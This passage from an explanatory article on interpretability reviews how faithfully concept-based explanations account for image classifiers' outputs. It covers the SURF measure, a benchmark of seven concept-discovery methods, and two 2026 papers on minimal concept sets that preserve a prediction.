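Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they built. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs in about a hundred classes. The first explanation was perfect and used each class's last-layer weights as that class's only concept. The second kept these weights as the concept directions but gave them random importances, and the third used random directions and random importances. The table shows the probability error under SURF and under the surrogate models from ICE and ConceptSHAP.

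| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| random directions and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error rises at each step. ICE's surrogate rebuilds the activations from the concepts and never uses the importances, so random importances leave its score unchanged. The score does change when the directions are random, so it is a reasonable test of the directions alone.

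ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best when everything was random. It has about a million learned parameters, so a good result may reflect its training more than the explanation. But part of its failure may come from how Kumar and Ahuja adapted it. Yeh and colleagues designed it for concepts shared by all classes, but here it had to estimate each class's score from a single concept. A second version with a different training objective did badly on all three explanations.

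SURF's results also need careful interpretation, because it penalizes a wrong scale almost as heavily as meaningless concepts. With the right directions and random importances, the estimate still picked the classifier's top class 97.5% of the time, but the probability error was almost as large as when everything was random. The random importances were all below 1, which probably made the scores too small and the probabilities too even.

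### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts without labels, using five concepts per class. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50. The last column shows how closely the estimate's ranking of the classes matches the classifier's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Top class matched | Probability error | Score error | Rank correlation |
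|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

ICE matched the classifier's top class 98.9% of the time but had a probability error of 0.628. This can happen if ICE's probabilities for the top class are too low. For example, if the classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.95 and ICE gives it 0.32, with the rest spread thinly over a hundred other classes, the top class matches and the error is about 0.63. But ICE shrinking all the scores by the same factor can't fully explain the results, because that would keep the classes in the same order, and ICE's order had almost no relation to the classifier's.

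The sparse autoencoder did best, but its probability error of 0.195 still means it misplaced about a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the original model.

The ranking also depended on the task. On a network that recognises attributes of faces, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's yes-or-no predictions and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%, while ConceptSHAP and CDISCO were close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The other methods could not run on that network or did not suit the task.

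Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. First, most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts describe other images poorly. For example, the directions in a "ski resort" dictionary come only from images of ski resorts, but they also have to produce a low score for a photograph of a kitchen. Second, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the full class score only by including a remainder that users can't interpret, so SURF leaves it out.

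### Why the surrogate comes back

Kumar and Ahuja read a network's concepts without a surrogate but use one to evaluate them, because a list of concepts makes no prediction by itself. To say that "snow, mountain and trees" explains an answer, one has to say how these concepts combine to produce it, and any rule for combining them is a simpler model of the classifier. They want the rule to be as simple as possible because it represents the calculation a reader would have to do mentally.

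Unlike the surrogates that LIME and similar methods fit, this one is neither trained to imitate the classifier nor offered as the explanation. If its estimates are poor, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. Good estimates still leave the usual doubt about surrogates, which is that two calculations can give the same outputs by different steps. That doubt is smaller at the last layer, where the classifier itself computes a weighted sum.

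A plain weighted sum is still a demanding standard, because some of the methods' importances were not designed to be used as weights. ConceptSHAP's, for instance, are shares of a completeness score, which is based on accuracy, so there is no particular reason why multiplying them by the amount of each concept should give a class score. A poor result could mean that the method found the wrong concepts, or only that its importances are in different units. Fitting one scaling factor per method before the comparison would help separate these possibilities, but it would break SURF's rule against learning anything. Also, a user who only wants to know why the classifier scored "ski resort" above "glacier" may not care about errors in the other classes.

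In another respect, the standard is too easy to meet. The perfect explanation in the check on random concepts amounted to saying that the classifier answers "ski resort" when the activations point in the "ski resort" direction, which is completely faithful but uninformative. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of whether people understand the concepts.

SURF also applies only to the last layer, because the steps from an earlier layer to the output are not a weighted sum. It can't assess Bau and colleagues' snow unit, for example, which is followed by three fully connected layers. Kůr and colleagues derive limits on the error for some non-linear cases, but these can be far too loose to be useful. In their test with a non-linear decoder, the limit was 100 to 1,000 or more times the actual error. For units deep inside a network, removing them is still the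 more practical test.

### Small sets that preserve the answer

Two papers from 2026 describe searches for a small set of concepts that is enough to keep the classifier's answer the same. This is a weaker goal than fully accounting for the outputs.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts, meaning one with no unnecessary members, that preserves the classifier's answer when all other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the answer.

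1. Take a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts and obtain a direction for each from CLIP's text encoder.
2. Convert the classifier's activations for a photograph into CLIP's space with a learned linear map.
3. Erase every concept except those in a candidate set.
4. Convert the result back and run the last part of the classifier.
5. If the answer is unchanged, drop concepts from the set until no more can go.

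Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the classifier gives the same answer no matter which of the other concepts are removed. With 200 concepts, testing whether a single one is sufficient would take 2¹⁹⁹ checks. The paper therefore assumes that restoring a concept never changes the classifier's answer away from the original, which makes erasing all the others at once the hardest case. Its experiments support this assumption, but it could fail when a concept counts against the answer.

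"Harbour" alone was enough to explain the classification of some ship photographs, and "forest" that of some deer photographs, which suggests that the classifiers relied on the surroundings. But a single image can have many such explanations, so it would be wrong to call any one of them the reason for the classifier's answer. One version of the search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per photograph for cars that a ResNet18 recognised correctly, and about 10,000 for satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture. Ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover all the images in most of the cases studied, so a user can start with a short list.

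Some sets are also strange, such as one for "ship" that consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The classifier may respond to something sausage-shaped, or the direction called "sausage" may represent something else. Erasing nearly the whole vocabulary also creates activations unlike those any photograph produces. One of the three erasing techniques often changed VGG19's answer before it had erased anything, so the researchers stopped using it for that network.

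*OPTIMUS-Prime* avoids erasure and gives a mathematical guarantee. Its concepts are single units in the layer before the class scores, each with an activation between 0 and 1. It fixes some units at their actual activations and lets the rest take any value in that range. The fixed units are sufficient if the predicted class still scores highest whatever values the other units take.

To compare "cat" with "dog", let d be a unit's weight for "cat" minus its weight for "dog". A free unit does the most damage at 0 if d is positive and at 1 if d is negative, so

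worst-case lead = sum of activation × d over the fixed units + sum of the negative d's over the free units

plus the difference between the two classes' constants. Suppose that this difference is zero and that three units have d = 2, 1 and −0.5, with activations of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Fixing only the first unit gives a lead of 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so that unit alone guarantees "cat" over "dog". With more classes, the lead must be positive against every rival. The search starts with all the units fixed and frees them one at a time as long as the guarantee holds. The order affects which units remain, so this set is not unique either.

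In a test with cats, dogs and birds, the search that gave the smallest sets still needed an average of 354 of the 512 units. These sets are minimal in the logical sense, but they are far too long to read, and the units have no names. The sets are large because the guarantee covers every combination of activations, including many that no photograph could produce. The guarantee also requires a bounded layer followed directly by a weighted sum. The researchers therefore limited the activations during training and then replaced the network's last two layers with a single new one, so the guarantee applies to the modified classifier, not the one they first trained.
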